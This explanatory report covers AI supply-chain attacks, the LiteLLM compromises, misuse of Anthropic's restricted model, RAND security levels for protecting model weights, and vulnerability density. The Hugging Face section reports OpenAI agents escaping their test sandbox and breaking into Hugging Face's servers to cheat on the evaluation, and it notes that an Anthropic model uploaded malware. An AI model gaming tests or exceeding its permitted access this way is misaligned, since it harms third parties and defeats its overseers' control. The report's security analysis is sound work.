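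FutureSearch also found 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, of which 2,054 (88%) would have accepted a malicious version. The 88% figure overstates the share of installations at risk, because many applications keep a file that specifies the exact version of each package they use. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations during the attack took the newest version.

PyPI recommends such files and suggests waiting a few days before installing any new release. A three-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions. It would also delay security fixes, so some update tools skip the wait for those.

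### The rest of the campaign

Stolen credentials let attackers compromise more packages, which steal more credentials. Trend Micro describes a worm that used stolen publishing tokens to infect 28 packages in under a minute. All 28 belonged to one publisher, so the episode doesn't show how far such a worm can spread between publishers.

Otto reports that the campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations, took more than 500,000 credentials and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to clean up. Victims of the malicious Trivy release included the European Commission and GitHub. The FBI official whom Otto quotes says only that the code "potentially compromised" more than a thousand organisations. That count may include organisations that installed the malicious code but replaced their keys in time to avoid losing anything valuable.

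On 26 August, Australian police charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. Charlie Eriksen, a malware researcher at Aikido Security, told Otto to expect another such group because the conditions that produced this one had not changed.

### From Mercor to Anthropic's restricted model

The malicious LiteLLM packages reportedly reached Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data made by human experts. Details from the breach then reportedly helped outsiders use Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was sharing only with selected organisations. They got in through a contractor's access and used the model from its first day, 7 April 2026.

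If these reports are right, a badly configured process at Aqua helped lead, about six weeks later, to strangers using a model that Anthropic had judged too risky for general release. The attackers would have moved from a scanner to a library, then to a data supplier, and then to a contractor. The evidence that the scanner and library were compromised is much better than the evidence for the supplier and contractor, because several security companies could download and analyze the malicious packages, but outsiders can't inspect Mercor's systems or the contractor's account.

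Using a model through somebody else's account is much less serious than stealing its weights, because the developer can close the account. Still, the case shows how hard it is to restrict a model to trusted partners. Suppose a developer shares a model with 50 organisations, roughly the number in Project Glasswing, and each has an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one does so is

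1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Organisations share suppliers, so their chances of being compromised are not independent. A breach at one data company can help an attacker against several of its customers at once, much as a shared flaw endangers a whole fleet of robots.

### A key that LiteLLM did not revoke

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe the changes, which included separating the steps of the build and using short-lived credentials. Attackers still published another malicious version on 21 October.

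Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to 27 May, when somebody at the company put a settings file containing a master key in a public repository. The company quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter an experimental system for running AI agents. That system held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, although the system needed only permission to propose code changes. With the token, the attacker could control every repository and steal credentials from two engineers.

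LiteLLM normally required each release to be approved from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That week, to publish fixes faster, it had relaxed the rule so that any engineer could approve a release started by another. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the malicious release and another to approve it. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, so relaxing it probably just made the attack harder to notice.

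In March, the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded directly to PyPI. FutureSearch argued that Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that accepts uploads only from a project's approved release process, would have prevented this. That safeguard does not cover attacks like the one in October, when the attacker controlled the release process itself and used it to build and sign the malicious version. A signature shows which process produced a package, but not whether an attacker controlled that process.

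The malicious release appeared at about 11:40 UTC. The company noticed shortly before 13:00, and PyPI's copies were frozen by 13:23. Removing the copies in another format took until 14:20 because staff had to wake the people with access. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). About four and a half hours after the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

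### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, left the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing solutions the site might host.

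Some of Hugging Face's users had accidentally published their access credentials. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 of these credentials in one public dataset and confirmed that the matching accounts could upload files. The credentials were useful but perhaps not essential, since anyone can open an account on the site and upload a dataset.

The service that processed those uploads was a more serious weakness. Hugging Face's servers open datasets automatically, for example to show visitors the first few rows. The service trusted settings inside the files, so a specially made dataset could make a server reveal its own credentials or run commands. As with UniPwn, the Bluetooth attack on Unitree's robots, the system treated data as commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has closed both routes.

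A server that opens strangers' files is likely to be compromised eventually, so a cautious designer would give it access to almost nothing else. Hugging Face's servers had access to much more. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) describes a single shared credential with full rights over a cluster, a group of servers managed together. OpenAI reports that its agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. David C's advice to limit a language model's privileges would have helped here too, although the component that failed was ordinary software.

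The agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging. According to the company, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026), and the agents only simulated the cloud commands that would have destroyed something. An attack with so many failures should be easy to notice. If each action had an independent chance of just 1 in 10,000 of provoking a response that ended the attack, the agents would have had only a

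0.9999¹⁷⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 17%

chance of completing all of them. The real chance per action was probably not constant, and many of the actions took place on another company's system, where Hugging Face could not see them. But Hugging Face had monitoring, and the agents still moved through its systems for a weekend, which is further evidence that AISI's undefended test networks resemble some real ones.

### When each company noticed

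Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July, apparently about two days after the agents first reached its servers. An AI system that sorts security alerts had connected several signals. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which implies that this did not happen reliably before.

Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained many real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The attacking models, by contrast, were running with most of their safeguards switched off.

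OpenAI took longer to realise that its own models were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its test systems. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

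OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test and decided not to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal service. Staff shut the service down, made repairs and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI now concedes that it could have acted sooner on some of these signs.

The damage was limited largely because of what the agents were looking for. Hugging Face distributes models and datasets to a large part of the AI industry, so a criminal with the same access might have tried to alter them. The agents changed a private code repository and proposed an edit to it, but the edit never reached a release. Hugging Face says that it found no tampering with public models or datasets and that its published software was clean.

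### Malicious uploads to model platforms

Attackers can reach Hugging Face's visitors by uploading something harmful under an attractive name, without breaking into the site. In May 2026, somebody uploaded a fake "privacy filter" model. People looking for such a tool are likely to have sensitive data on their computers, which makes them good targets.

The download count on a model's page is a poor measure of how many people such an upload harmed. A simple script can download the same file thousands of times, and an uploader has a reason to do this because a high count makes a model look trustworthy. Some downloads also come from security scanners and researchers. PyPI's count for LiteLLM is more reliable because LiteLLM already had millions of real downloads a week, and the download rate for the malicious versions was consistent with that.

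Popularity is weak evidence that a model is safe. A company can instead check that the model was uploaded from its developer's verified account, and can refuse file formats that run code when loaded. Refusing those formats doesn't help if instructions on the model's page lead someone to run a separate program.

AI models have also uploaded malicious packages. G DATA mentions one that an Anthropic model uploaded to PyPI, which infected 15 systems in less than an hour. That number is small compared with LiteLLM's download counts, which don't measure how many systems were infected.

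### Comparing the cases

| Case | Entry point | Time to detection | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Publishing token stolen through Trivy | 1 hour 19 minutes from upload | About 119,000 downloads of malware that stole credentials |
| Mythos Preview | A contractor's access, with details from Mercor | Not given | Outsiders used a restricted model |
| Hugging Face | Leaked user credentials and the dataset service | About 2 days for Hugging Face, 8 for OpenAI | Code run on 41 servers, four private repositories copied |
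| LiteLLM, October | Master key leaked in May | 11 days from break-in, under 80 minutes from upload | About 49,000 downloads, stolen cloud credentials tried |

The two malicious LiteLLM releases were discovered within about 80 minutes because thousands of strangers were installing them and anyone could raise the alarm. By then, the attacker who broke into LiteLLM in October had been inside for 11 days, and only the company could have noticed. An attacker who wants to copy model weights has no reason to publish anything, so the 11 days are a better guide to how long such an attack could go unnoticed, though a very rough one because they come from a single case.

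In these cases, credentials that should have been cancelled or limited mattered more than new software flaws. Aqua did not replace all of its credentials, and LiteLLM removed a leaked key from public view without revoking it. Hugging Face is a partial exception, because the agents also exploited flaws in its dataset service that the company had not known about. Even there, the flaws would have done much less harm if the servers had held credentials with narrower rights.

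The damage is harder to compare because download counts measure how many times people fetched the malware, not what it stole, while the Hugging Face figures count servers that the agents controlled. Stolen credentials may also stay useful for months, so some of the harm from the LiteLLM attacks may not have appeared yet.

### What case reports leave out

A compromise enters the public record only if somebody detects it and somebody then discloses it. If *N* is the true number of compromises, *d* the share that victims detect and *r* the share of those that become public, the number of public cases is

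*N* × *d* × *r*.

If victims detected half of all compromises and two-fifths of the detected cases became public, ten public cases would mean fifty in total. Nobody knows the actual shares, and they surely differ by type of attack. An attack on a public package is hard to keep secret, but a company that discovers an intruder reading its research files may have no duty to tell anyone.

Victims also write many of the accounts. They have the best access to the evidence, but they also have an interest in how the attack is perceived. For example, LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes makes the March attack look much smaller than PyPI's records do, and other companies have repeated that figure. The low figure need not be dishonest, since early accounts are often wrong. Wang acknowledges that some of the company's updates during the October attack were inaccurate, and presents the later account as correct.

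OpenAI's report is more credible because it includes details that embarrass the company, such as the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. The report also says that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research will publish their own findings on how the models behaved. Readers still depend mostly on OpenAI's own account of its internal security decisions.

Even a victim that investigates carefully may not learn who attacked it. When Hugging Face first announced the intrusion, it did not know which model had carried it out. OpenAI later found the matching credentials on its own side and disclosed which model was responsible.

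## The security record of large organisations and what it implies for AI companies

AI companies are too young to have a long security record. To estimate how well these companies can guard their secrets, people look at older organisations that had plenty of money and strong reasons to avoid a breach.

### What breach statistics count

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of breaches. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 that police forces, incident-response firms and emergency response teams shared with Verizon, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* reports a sample of 31,000 incidents, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches.

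Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that in 31% of breaches, the attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw. Stolen credentials, the leading entry point a year earlier, accounted for 13%. Third parties, such as suppliers, were involved in 48% of breaches. That share had risen by 60%, so it must have been about 30% a year earlier.

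Patching also became slower, with the median time to patch a flaw fully rising from 32 days to 43. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as already used by attackers, down from 38% the year before. One likely reason is that the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix. By comparison, Mandiant found that for flaws disclosed in 2023, the first known attack came an average of five days after the patch. Verizon thinks AI has cut the time attackers need from months to hours, but its data end before the release of the models that did well in AISI's range tests.

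These percentages are shares of breaches, not the chance that an organisation will suffer one. Suppose that breaches through software flaws stayed constant while all other breaches halved. The share due to flaws would rise from 31% to

31 / (31 + 34.5) ≈ 47%,

although no organisation had become more likely to suffer that kind of breach. The number of confirmed breaches in the sample rose from 12,195 to more than 22,000 in a year, but that doesn't show that breaches nearly doubled either, because the total depends on who contributes cases.

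Estimating how often organisations are breached requires surveying those that had no breach as well as those that did. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) did this with a random sample of 2,112 businesses, of which 43% reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Among the 155 large businesses, those with at least 250 employees, 69% did. Because the sample included so few large businesses, the true figure for them could be from about 62% to 76%.

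The survey's definition is very broad, however. About half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages, and the median cost of the most disruptive incident was £0. Of all businesses, 3% had suffered a cyber crime other than phishing. IET's *The UK Cyber Reality Check 2026* reports that about four in five organisations in the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which follows the same medium-sized and large organisations over time, had some kind of incident in a year. If these rates are applied to an AI company, they need the caveat that most of the incidents were minor.

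The first survey also found that only 40% of the businesses that identified a breach or attack reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the business, which gives some idea of how much outsiders miss. The survey can't count breaches that businesses never noticed. It also doesn't measure how often foreign states steal closely guarded secrets, which matters most for model weights. Researchers have had to rely on individual cases for that.

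### Four organisations with strong reasons to be secure

When it was breached, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) held the forms on which applicants for security clearances listed their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. Attackers first got into its network in July 2012, according to Identity Week's *OPM slammed in congressional report on biometric leak*. OPM learned of them in March 2014. In May 2014, while OPM was watching them, a second intruder logged in with a contractor's stolen credentials and stayed after OPM expelled the original attackers.

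The attackers who breached the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) took 5.6 million fingerprints and sensitive files on 21.5 million people, according to Tom's Hardware's *House Oversight Committee Blames Former OPM Leadership*. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that the full loss will never be known for certain because OPM kept poor records of activity on its network.

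After a year-long investigation, published as the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), House Republicans blamed "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*. They concluded that basic security measures could have delayed, reduced or perhaps prevented the theft, and accused OPM of misleading the public by denying that the 2014 and 2015 breaches were connected, according to FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016). The committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, rejected the findings, saying the investigation contained factual errors and ignored the contractors' mistakes, according to *U.S. personnel management hack preventable, congressional probe finds* (2016).

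The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, lost some of its own hacking tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in August 2016. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, a tool that exploits a Windows flaw Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Criminals and states soon used it against computers whose owners had not installed the patch. RAND (2024) reports that one of the resulting attacks, WannaCry, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

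The US government has never explained publicly how the tools got out. Courts convicted an NSA employee and a contractor of taking classified material home, but prosecutors charged neither with giving it to the Shadow Brokers. The CIA lost hacking tools to WikiLeaks in the same period. Its internal review concluded that the agency might never have noticed the theft if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state instead of having them published.

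SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. Attackers had broken into the company by September 2019. They planted malware on the server that built Orion from its source code. During each build, the malware swapped in a malicious file, and SolarWinds then signed the result as genuine. An attacker later used the same basic idea against LiteLLM, making LiteLLM's own release process build and sign a malicious version.

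From March 2020, about 18,000 SolarWinds customers received a malicious update. The attackers then broke further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. In April 2021 the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Investigators have not publicly established how the attackers first got into SolarWinds. The White House created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, and told it to review this attack first, but the board examined a flaw in the Log4j software library instead.

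The board did review a 2023 intrusion at Microsoft. Hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Anyone with the key could forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, and a flaw in Microsoft's software let those tokens open business and government mailboxes too.

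Microsoft had meant to retire the key in 2021 but left it active, and could not establish how the hackers got it. The board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

| Intrusion | Time before discovery | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| OPM, first intruder | About 20 months | Another government agency |
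| OPM, second intruder | About 11 months | OPM's own security team |
| NSA tools | Not public, though the first files released were about three years old | The Shadow Brokers, by publishing them |
| SolarWinds | At least 15 months at the company, about nine at its customers | FireEye, a security company that was also a victim |
| Microsoft | About a month in the mailboxes, unknown for the key | The US State Department, a customer |

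Only one of these five intrusions was clearly first noticed by the organisation that held the secret. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the Microsoft intrusion because it had paid for more detailed logs and written its own alert. Theft of model weights could therefore go unnoticed, because a thief who copies them does not need to touch a customer's systems or publish anything.

The official findings are also biased. Investigators who know a breach happened can nearly always find a basic measure that would have stopped it, but they rarely check how many other organisations lacked it and came to no harm.

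### How writers on AI have used such cases

Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compiled a list of high-stakes security breaches. In one, Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013 and stole designs. Muehlhauser and a colleague, Claire Zabel, had argued in 2019 that security expertise could be crucial for reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

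Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, a researcher in AI governance, built on the list in 2022. Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, call such breaches "reference class failures", because AI developers belong to the same class of organisation as the victims. Their argument has three steps:

1. An AI developer depends on a huge amount of software, hardware and people, any of which an attacker could exploit. The core of the Linux operating system alone has more than 20 million lines of code.
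2. States are likely to want advanced AI for military or economic reasons, and what matters is whether they believe it is valuable, even if they are wrong.
3. Most attempts to protect complex, valuable systems against capable states have failed, including the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

They conclude that AI developers need to make an extraordinary effort, well beyond normal commercial security, but not that the effort would be hopeless.

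Jeffrey Ladish gave more cases in his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Chinese attackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into its less secure contractors and moving from there to others. Lapsus$, a loose group that probably included teenagers, took source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from the chipmaker Nvidia. The group got in by deceiving people and needed no zero-days.

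The F-35 theft suggests that a determined state can get around strong defences by attacking a supplier, while the Nvidia breach shows that one very rich company had not protected itself against cheap attacks. Companies can protect themselves against cheap attacks with existing measures, so listing the two kinds of breach together makes the average breach look harder to prevent than it was.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

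In its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND tried to replace general comparisons with a list of specific threats. The report describes 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups that range from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND included an attack if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts said it had happened in secret. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government specialists and security staff from leading AI companies.

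It then defined five grades of attacker by the size of the operation they could mount, and five matching security levels, each of which includes all the measures from the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Largest operation it should stop | Examples of added measures |
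|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
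| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

SL3 is an awkward category because it combines criminal groups with insiders, who may have little money or skill but a great deal of access. RAND put them together because defending against them costs about the same. The definitions of SL4 and SL5 are also weaker than they first appear. An SL4 system should stop "most" standard state operations, and an SL5 system is one that somebody could plausibly claim would stop most top-priority state operations.

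The experts scored each attack from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each grade of attacker. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate the scores. The final scores are rough summaries of opinion, not calculated averages, because some experts gave only ranges or comments. RAND rejected any claim that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a certain kind of attacker could never use a method it had already used.

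A score measures the chance that one operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with SL1 protection. The attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. The scores therefore don't give the probability that a state could steal a particular AI company's weights. RAND used them mainly to decide which security level should include each defence. If a method scored above 1 for a grade of attacker, the matching level had to include a defence against it. Eight of the 38 methods scored above 1 only for state attackers, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

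The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed about states. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The framework's judgements are therefore least certain for the most capable attackers. RAND suspects it may have underestimated these attackers, because officials said most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

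Limits on outgoing data were another point of dispute. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending a one-terabyte model through a connection limited to 1 million bits per second would take

8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds,

or about 93 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. RAND estimates that leading models take up terabytes. Some experts considered such limits extremely useful and cheap. Others thought that they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The limit also does nothing to stop somebody carrying out a disk.

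In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that ordinary commercial products could not protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Companies normally make money from a model by selling access to it, which requires connecting it to the internet somehow, so they cannot also keep it offline, the most secure arrangement. RAND recommended developing specialised hardware to reduce this conflict.

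### Protecting ideas as well as weights

Limiting outgoing data does not protect a secret that fits in a sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to build. They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal such insights, six of which were new. The new ones include reading over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of a person in conversation and getting them from former employees.

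Insights seem easier to steal than weights because they exist in code, documents, meetings and people's heads. The larger number of attacks does not by itself show this. The experts rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed credentials and exploiting incorrect settings. They worried most about people, such as an employee who says too much at a conference.

A stolen training technique can be worth more than a stolen model, because the thief can use it in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But a thief can run stolen weights immediately, whereas a technique is useful only to a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Many techniques also lose their value within months because competitors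 discover them independently.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, where each person learns only what their job requires. At the higher levels, this would restrict researchers' travel and conversations. It could also slow research, perhaps harming the company more than an occasional theft would.

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into a standard that companies could implement. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

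The plan puts research and training on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights sit there in even more isolated "Weight Enclaves", which run only code that the company has tested and signed. Each enclave must be in a single building. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent anyone from stealing the weights even if the other defences failed, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. Traffic between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose it.

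This design suits a company that uses its best model internally to do AI research, which the Task Force treats as the main case. It would not protect another copy of the weights on ordinary servers that answer customers' questions. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that it might also rule out training one model across several distant sites.

They leave two larger problems open. Private companies may be unable to check employees' backgrounds well enough without government help. Anything that enters the network, including training data, could also contain an attack, and nobody can reliably detect an attack by a skilled attacker. The poisoning experiments support that concern, since most data filters in one test found none of the poisoned examples.

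Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but the Task Force notes that they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a US government framework for AI data centres. Auditors do not yet have a finished standard to check against, so a statement that a company is "at SL3" is an informed guess.

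### Where AI companies stand

In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts them at roughly SL3. If both are right, the companies improved somewhat but still could not reliably keep out state attackers. Neither judgement comes from an audit, and the second relies partly on what the companies have published.

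The companies' own claims are fairly modest. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its strengthened security would stop most non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights. The claim did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. RAND's SL3 covers insiders as senior as a leading researcher, so Anthropic's claim fell slightly short of SL3.

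Anthropic has since described some stronger measures in its February 2026 risk report. It says it allows only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure, and limits outgoing data, but through the network instead of the hardware that SL4 calls for. A company can therefore meet parts of one level while missing parts of a lower one. RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, because an attacker needs only one route.

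OpenAI's safety framework requires extra security during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level, even if the company never releases it. The essay criticises OpenAI for giving little detail about these measures. The lack of detail matters more now that OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for their hacking ability.

Past incidents are another check on these claims. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology, the kind of theft Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe. The essay called Anthropic's basic security weak because of its security failures in 2026, which included outsiders' use of Mythos Preview through a contractor. These failures fit poorly with SL3, which requires suppliers to be about as secure as the company itself, but none of them involved the theft of weights.

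RAND cites one clear case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of a leading model leaked. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted it online within about a week. In early 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an early model. Both companies had given the weights to outsiders, so the leaks provide little evidence about how hard it is to break into a company that does not share its weights.

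### How far the comparison holds

A list of breaches can't show how often organisations fail to protect their secrets, because it doesn't include the total number that were attacked. Forty organisations that lost important secrets could be 40 of the 50 that a capable state tried to steal from, a failure rate of 80%, or 40 of 4,000, a rate of 1%. Adding one more breach to the list barely helps to distinguish between these cases.

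The lists also omit breaches that nobody discovered. Ladish points out that most of the targets named in leaked NSA records never appear in public reports of breaches. Omitting these breaches makes security look better than it is, while omitting successful defences makes it look worse. Nobody knows which effect is larger, though undiscovered breaches probably matter more for top-priority state operations.

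Some organisations have kept important secrets, but even Bletchley Park, a famous example, succeeded only partly. Thousands of people worked there while Britain broke German codes during the Second World War, yet Germany did not find out during the war and the British public heard little until 1974. But one member of staff, John Cairncross, had been recruited by the Soviet Union, then Britain's ally, and passed it decoded messages.

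The private key that anchors the internet's domain name system is a closer comparison, because it is a digital file that many attackers would like to have. Its operators keep it inside tamper-resistant devices at two secure sites and use it in filmed ceremonies a few times a year. No theft of it is publicly known. Microsoft's stolen key was similar, but it stayed active for years in an online service. Model weights are more like Microsoft's key, because thousands of chips may use them all day. They are also far larger than any key, which makes them slower to copy but impossible to keep in a small sealed device.

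AI companies differ from the victims in ways that could make the companies more or less secure. OPM relied on outdated technology (Krebs on Security, 2016), while a young company can start with modern cloud services and stronger logins. It can also focus its defences on a few files, whereas OPM had to let many officials search its records.

AI companies hire quickly, often from a research culture that values publishing. They use large amounts of open-source software and have to serve customers over the internet. The NSA lost its hacking tools even though it could investigate its staff far more thoroughly than a private employer can.

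Microsoft is probably the most informative of the four cases. It is a rich technology company with a large security team and a modern cloud business, so neither outdated technology nor lack of money explains its failure. AI companies also depend on firms like Microsoft. If an AI company rents computers from a cloud provider, a key stolen from the provider could expose the AI company even if its own staff make no mistakes. A compromise of network software like Orion could do the same.

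The record supports the limited conclusion that money and a strong motive do not guarantee security against a capable state, and that the victim may be the last to know of a breach. It doesn't support a specific probability that a given AI company will have its weights stolen. The most useful new evidence for estimating that probability would be the results of every serious attempt to steal weights with the company's permission, including the attempts that failed. RAND already includes attacks by a well-funded outside team among its SL3 measures. Such tests would still omit some of what a state can do, because a hired team cannot lawfully threaten an engineer's family or spend five years placing a spy.

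## Whether the supply of undiscovered weaknesses runs out

Rich organisations still lose secrets, possibly because their software contains more weaknesses than anyone can find. If there are only a few weaknesses, a determined owner could find and fix nearly all of them, but if there is always another, the owner would do better to patch quickly and limit what an intruder can reach.

### Scarce or plentiful

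Schneier raised this question in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* in 2014, in the debate over whether the US government should report the zero-days it found or keep them for its own use. If vulnerabilities are sparse, every repair deprives attackers of one they might have used. If they are plentiful, two countries searching the same program will mostly find different ones, so repairing those found by one country will hardly slow the other.

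Dan Geer, the security chief at the investment firm In-Q-Tel, answered in a speech the same year. He said that fixing one flaw makes a real difference if there are six, but no detectable difference if there are 6,000. Geer thought the number was low enough for the US government to buy up the world's supply, by offering ten times any rival bid, and publish everything it bought. The high price would attract more searchers, and publication would make other countries' stockpiles worthless. Someone who refused to sell would risk another searcher finding the same flaw and selling it first. Geer expressed one doubt, according to a copy of the speech at Kill Screen. He thought machine-written code might change the analysis, but he couldn't yet tell in which direction.

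Schneier thought that vulnerabilities were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and an attacker could find any one of 50 of them in a day but would need a month to find any of the others. Fixing those 50 leaves 95% of the flaws in place, yet the attacker now needs a month instead of a day. On this view, tools that remove the easily found flaws are worth having even if the supply never runs out.

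Others doubted that searching for vulnerabilities was useful at all. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), Rescorla asked what measurable benefit so much skilled work had produced, at a time when one version of Internet Explorer could have 39 published vulnerabilities in a year.

Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) takes a position between these. Researchers can nearly exhaust the flaws in a heavily studied program such as Chrome, but there is far too much other code, changing too fast, for them to do the same everywhere. Geer's *Curves of Error* (2019) roughly estimated that 100 billion lines of new code a year, at 40 flaws per 1,000 lines, would bring 4 billion new flaws, though only some would be vulnerabilities. The evidence from robots fits Errata Security's view. Two people found two serious flaws in a Unitree robot dog in a week, a rate that would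 be remarkable for Chrome.

### Spring's argument that there is always another

Spring tried to settle the question with the theory of computation. His argument has four steps.

1. Rice's theorem states that no single method can take any program at all and always correctly answer a given yes-or-no question about what the program does, unless the answer is the same for every program.
2. "Does this program ever violate its security policy?" is such a question.
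3. No method can therefore list all the vulnerabilities in every program.
4. Real software is close enough to the idealised programs of the theorem for the conclusion to apply to it.

An example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose somebody had a checker that could tell whether any program would ever reveal a password. They could take any program that has no access to the password and add an instruction at the end that reveals it. The checker would flag the new program only if the original one finishes, so they could use the checker to work out whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for all programs.

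Spring also examined the word "dense". In mathematics, an ordered set is dense if there is always another element between any two. Fractions are dense and whole numbers are not, although both are infinite. Vulnerabilities have no natural order, so Spring concedes that the term doesn't strictly apply to them, but he keeps its everyday meaning that there is always one more.

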